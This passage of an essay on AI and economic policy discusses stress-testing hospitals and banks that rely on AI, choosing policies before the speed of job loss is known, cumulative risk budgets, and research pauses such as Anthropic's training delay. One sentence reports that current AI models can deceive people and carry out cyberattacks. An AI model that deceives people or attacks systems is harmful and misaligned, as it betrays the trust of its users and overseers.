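Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the stress test from bank regulation to find out whether a hospital would survive the loss of its AI, which measuring influence doesn't show. In a bank stress test, the regulator invents a severe recession, with perhaps 10% unemployment and a crash in house prices, and estimates what each bank would lose. If a bank has $10 billion of capital, would lose $6 billion, and must keep at least $4.5 billion, it fails by $500 million. The regulator can then stop it paying dividends until it has built up more capital. Testing all the banks at once also shows whether one failure would bring down others.

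A regulator could help with the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes by testing against the same hypothetical shock every year, which could reveal falling resilience before a real shock arrived.

Vredenburgh says that methods for measuring society's vulnerability to AI still need work. The hard part is deciding what to measure in place of capital. For a hospital, a regulator might measure the share of patients that staff could treat during three days without AI, how many hours they would need to switch over, and how many of them had done the work by hand in the past year. The regulator would also have to know which hospitals rent the same model, because they could all lose it at once. If ten of them plan to call in the same agency nurses, each could pass when tested alone, even though there might be too few nurses for all ten in a shared outage. A hospital that failed the test could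 lose permission to automate anything else until it had rebuilt its reserve of trained people.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) find in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because institutions that rely on the same data and act quickly amplify each other's reactions. A useful test for finance would therefore also measure how many banks depend on the same data and models, how quickly their systems would sell in a panic, and whether the central bank could respond in time.

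The European Central Bank has tested 109 banks against AI-powered cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). Banks' own testing appears more limited. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that more than nine in ten banking executives believe they could withstand a large AI disruption, though about half have tested this only once and more than a quarter have never tested it.

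A stress test can mislead if its scenario is too mild. Before 2008 the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their regulator's stress tests, and then needed $191 billion of public money. The worst case in those tests was milder than the fall in house prices that followed. Choosing a scenario is harder for AI because nobody has seen a large AI failure yet.

### Why slow change rarely prompts action

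A slow decline gives governments no occasion to act like the crisis that preceded routine stress tests for banks. Vredenburgh points out that even a regulator who knows that danger is close may be unable to say which new AI system would cross the line, because the line is vague and each system adds so little to the danger. A politician who taxes automation also annoys firms and consumers immediately, while most of the benefit may come after the politician has left office.

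The employment gap for young Americans in exposed jobs, for example, has recently widened by only about a third of a point a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab published the latest figure under a headline that began with the absence of widespread displacement. The headline was accurate, but nothing in it forced anyone to act. Governments can also make slow change harder to see. In July 2026, beSpacific reports, China declined to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, which leaves no official target against which to measure a shortfall.

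That month, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham tried to create an occasion for action by organising a statement called "We Must Act Now". It warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints it in full. The signatories asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of very powerful AI, and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and within days there were nearly 2,000 signatories.

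The statement named no tax, law or deadline. Axios attributes the breadth of support to this vagueness, and the signatories include people who rarely agree, such as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. The statement is therefore good evidence that many economists take a rapid transformation seriously, but almost no evidence that they favour any of the policies above. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, wanted "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to the market, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

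John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers were being told to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the call to act, replied that AI companies are already steering the technology towards machines that displace people. Korinek answered in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but that with AI "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

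Cochrane's objection is strong against having officials choose the kinds of AI that companies may develop, because officials can't reliably tell in advance which kinds will complement workers. It is much weaker against the statement's request for research. A government doesn't hold back any technology by counting how many loan decisions people really make or finding out how long a hospital can run without its AI.

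## Choosing policies before the speed of change is known

A government needs years to build a good payment system or retraining programme, and it can't infer from a few quiet years in the labour market whether a sudden break is coming. It therefore has to choose policies before it knows how fast change will be, and a policy that suits one speed can do harm at the other. Germany's short-time work scheme, for example, replaces part of the pay that staff lose when their employer cuts their hours in a slump, so that firms keep them until customers return. In an occupation that machines are slowly taking over, the same scheme pays people to stay in jobs with no future. A tax on machines can do harm if change is sudden, because it encourages people to stay in jobs that a much better machine could then take all at once.

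### Preparing for an emergency or slowing the change

Suppose a government has enough money and political support for only one policy. It can prepare for an emergency, with benefits that start quickly and hospitals that can work without AI, or it can tax machines to slow automation. The losses below are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Loss if change is sudden | Loss if change is gradual |
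|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparation | 10 | 40 |
| Slowing tax | 50 | 15 |

If *p* is the chance that change is sudden, the expected losses are

$$L_{\text{prep}} = 10p + 40(1-p) = 40 - 30p, \qquad L_{\text{tax}} = 50p + 15(1-p) = 15 + 35p.$$

Preparation is better when *p* is above 25/65, or about 38%. The threshold is below one half because wrongly choosing the tax is the worse mistake. It adds 40 to the government's loss if change turns out to be sudden, while preparing for an emergency that never comes adds only 25.

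The threshold also depends on whether the tax works. At the rate AI's costs are falling, a 10% tax would delay automation by only weeks or a couple of months. If this makes the loss from gradual change under the tax 35 instead of 15, preparation is better once the chance of sudden change exceeds 11%. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, but rapid progress need not mean a sudden loss of jobs.

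The government may also be able to split its effort evenly between the two policies. If half the effort gives half the protection, the loss is 30 if change is sudden and 27.5 if it is gradual. Splitting never gives a lower average loss than the better single policy, but it rules out a loss of 40 or 50.

Splitting the effort looks much better if the first steps provide most of the protection. If half the effort provides 80% of the protection, the losses are 18 and 20, and splitting is the best choice whenever the chance of sudden change is between about 14% and 71%. The government then needs only a rough estimate of that chance. But some policies are worth little until they are complete. For example, benefit software can't pay anyone until it is finished. If half the effort provides only 30% of the protection, the losses are 38 and 32.5, and the government should choose one policy and complete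 it.

### Four scenarios for the United States

A government also has to plan for different amounts of job loss. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for the next 30 years. The scenarios add the effects of AI to official projections in which productivity outside farming grows 1.1% a year.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | What it adds to the policy options |
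|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | Letting benefits and public services keep pace with the economy |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | More progressive taxes, wider benefits or free services |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | Unemployment 1 point higher, participation 1 point lower | The richest fifth | Better unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training |
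| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | Public jobs, earlier retirement, basic income, higher taxes on capital, public ownership of shares |

In the first three scenarios, the economy is 16% larger after 30 years than projected, and in the fourth it is 35% larger. The extra growth doesn't automatically pay for the extra help. Federal debt is lower by 49% of GDP in both the second and fourth scenarios. The fourth has twice the extra productivity growth, but all its new income goes to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. A basic income of $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest.

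Dynan and colleagues compare the third scenario with the China shock, a surge of Chinese imports that eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2007. In that scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time and displaces many millions over a few decades. The losses would spread across the country instead of falling on a few factory regions, so local economies would be less likely to spiral downwards. Displaced people might still find it just as hard to get work that fits their skills. In the places most exposed to Chinese imports, employment eventually recovered, but almost entirely because new people took the jobs. Few of the workers who had lost their jobs found work again, so total employment can recover even when most displaced workers remain out of work.

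The four scenarios differ far more in how much changes than in how fast. Even in the fourth, job losses build up over three decades. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that a faster change would do more damage, because fewer of the affected workers could retire. A government could also test its plans against shorter scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030. In the modest case, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

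### The cost of waiting for better evidence

A government that waits can aim its policies at the problems that actually appear. But Dynan and colleagues point out that collecting data and reaching political agreement take time. Much of the policy debate about the China shock came after the damage had become entrenched. If AI's gains go mostly to a few owners of capital, those owners may become powerful enough to block the policies the government eventually chooses.

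Waiting also does more harm if change is sudden, because the government then learns the speed of change from the shock itself. In the invented example, suppose waiting leads to a loss of 20 if change is gradual and 45 if it is sudden. When the first steps bring most of the benefit, waiting is no better than splitting the effort if change is gradual and 27 worse if it is sudden.

Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest starting some policies on a small scale, such as help for displaced workers and modest public purchases of shares, and expanding them if necessary. A law could also make the expansion automatic. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Elmendorf compared preparing for large changes to buying insurance. The comparison fits help for displaced workers well, since people will continue to lose jobs to trade and older technologies even if they lose none to AI. It fits buying shares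 with borrowed money less well, because the government could lose money in a crash unrelated to automation.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply a similar test to AI safety. They favour measures that cost little, or are useful anyway, even if AI never automates its own research. They also want policies that ideally speed up the spread of existing AI, or at least slow it as little as possible. That rules out a general tax on automation. People who agree that policies should be robust can therefore still disagree about which policies qualify.

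### How many AI systems to judge at once

Regulators who approve AI systems face a related problem even if they know roughly how dangerous each system is. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that the precautionary principle can permit every new model when each is judged on its own, and can even count against caution if a model is useful, yet support stopping the whole series.

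The principle does not specify whether to judge the models individually or together, and no answer holds in both cases. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose a short horizon, as they have with climate change.

One remedy is to judge all the models planned for a year together. This catches more risk than judging each model separately, but it still misses how risk adds up over several years. A regulator who accepts a 5% risk every year accepts a risk of about 40% over ten years.

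A fixed budget for total risk works better. A budget of 5% would allow about ten models at 0.5% each, and a company could not get around it by splitting one large advance into several small ones. Since 1996, American pesticide law has similarly required regulators to add up people's exposure through food, water and home use, and to consider together pesticides that harm the body in the same way. Toxicologists can measure doses, but nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance. The budget would also need to cover every country's models, or developers could move to a country that ignored it.

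The exact limit would be arbitrary, but it could still be useful, as speed limits are. Until the risk can be measured better, a regulator could at least require every applicant to describe the total risk as well as the new model's share of it. For a hospital system, that might mean reporting how many hospitals already depend on the same AI.

### When a ban stores up a shock

A halt can create a new danger if it stops the wrong activity. If a ban stops the deployment of AI but not research, it builds up an overhang of capable systems that are not yet in use. Sterri and Skjelbred think research would continue, because investors could fund stronger systems while lobbying against the ban. If firms then adopted those systems suddenly, they could cause far more unemployment than gradual automation would have. The systems would also have had less testing in the real world.

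Suppose a country has 100 million workers, 3 million of whom retire each year, and AI becomes able to do another 2 million jobs each year. Without a ban on deployment, retirements more than cover the lost jobs. With a five-year ban, firms could automate 10 million jobs at once when it ends. If they catch up over the next two years, AI becomes able to do another 4 million jobs in that time, so they cut 14 million in total. Only 6 million people retire in those two years, so the other 8 million cuts fall on people who still want to work.

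If firms took ten years to catch up instead, all the job cuts could be made through retirements. The overhang is therefore most dangerous if firms can adopt AI quickly once they are allowed to. Firms were slow to adopt past technologies, which suggests they would be slow with AI too, though AI agents might help them reorganise faster.

A ban with a known end date would also give people time to save and students time to choose another career. But employers would need people to do the work until the ban ended, so some people would still hold those jobs on the last day.

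The case for delay is stronger when the extra time is used for research. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use AI.

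80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if companies stopped building stronger AI systems, people could still use today's systems and find new uses for them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years while existing AI stays in use. This kind of pause should make later job losses less abrupt, because the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for would narrow instead of widening.

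A research pause can still cause a different kind of shock when it ends. If the world's AI computing capacity kept tripling every year, labs would have nine times as much after two years and could train a far larger model as soon as the pause ended. A pause would therefore have to limit the chips available for training, or end in stages. Delay also harms people who are waiting for cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

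### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay will last at least six weeks, and the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

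The company also promised not to use each new frontier model for research into more capable AI until 14 days after training it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. The wait would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve.

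| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay does far less, setting back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the project's median estimate, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November.

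Even the longer waits would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. The delay grows more slowly than the wait, so if this pattern continued, a one-year delay would require waiting more than six months after every model. Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for its estimates.

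Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the low estimate, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, this is some evidence that the delay is real. The earlier mention also makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice.

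### A delay by several developers

Dangerous AI arrives when the fastest developer builds it, so one company's delay helps only until a rival catches up. Suppose three American labs would build dangerous AI in 12, 13 and 15 months, and a Chinese lab in 19. If only the leading lab waits six months, dangerous AI arrives one month later, but if all three American labs wait six months, it arrives six months later. Waiting more than seven months adds no further delay unless the Chinese lab slows down too.

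Competition makes even a shared delay among American companies hard to arrange, because each company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in autumn 2026 to improve security and run more tests, according to 80,000 Hours. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

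The Chinese lab's date might also move. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

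This makes a delay of several months plausible without China's agreement, but a two-year delay would exceed even the larger estimate of the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

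Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is an objection to pausing without China, and that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown. Their statement doesn't call for a pause now, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks slowing down deliberately would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he believes a planned response would be better than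 a panicked one.
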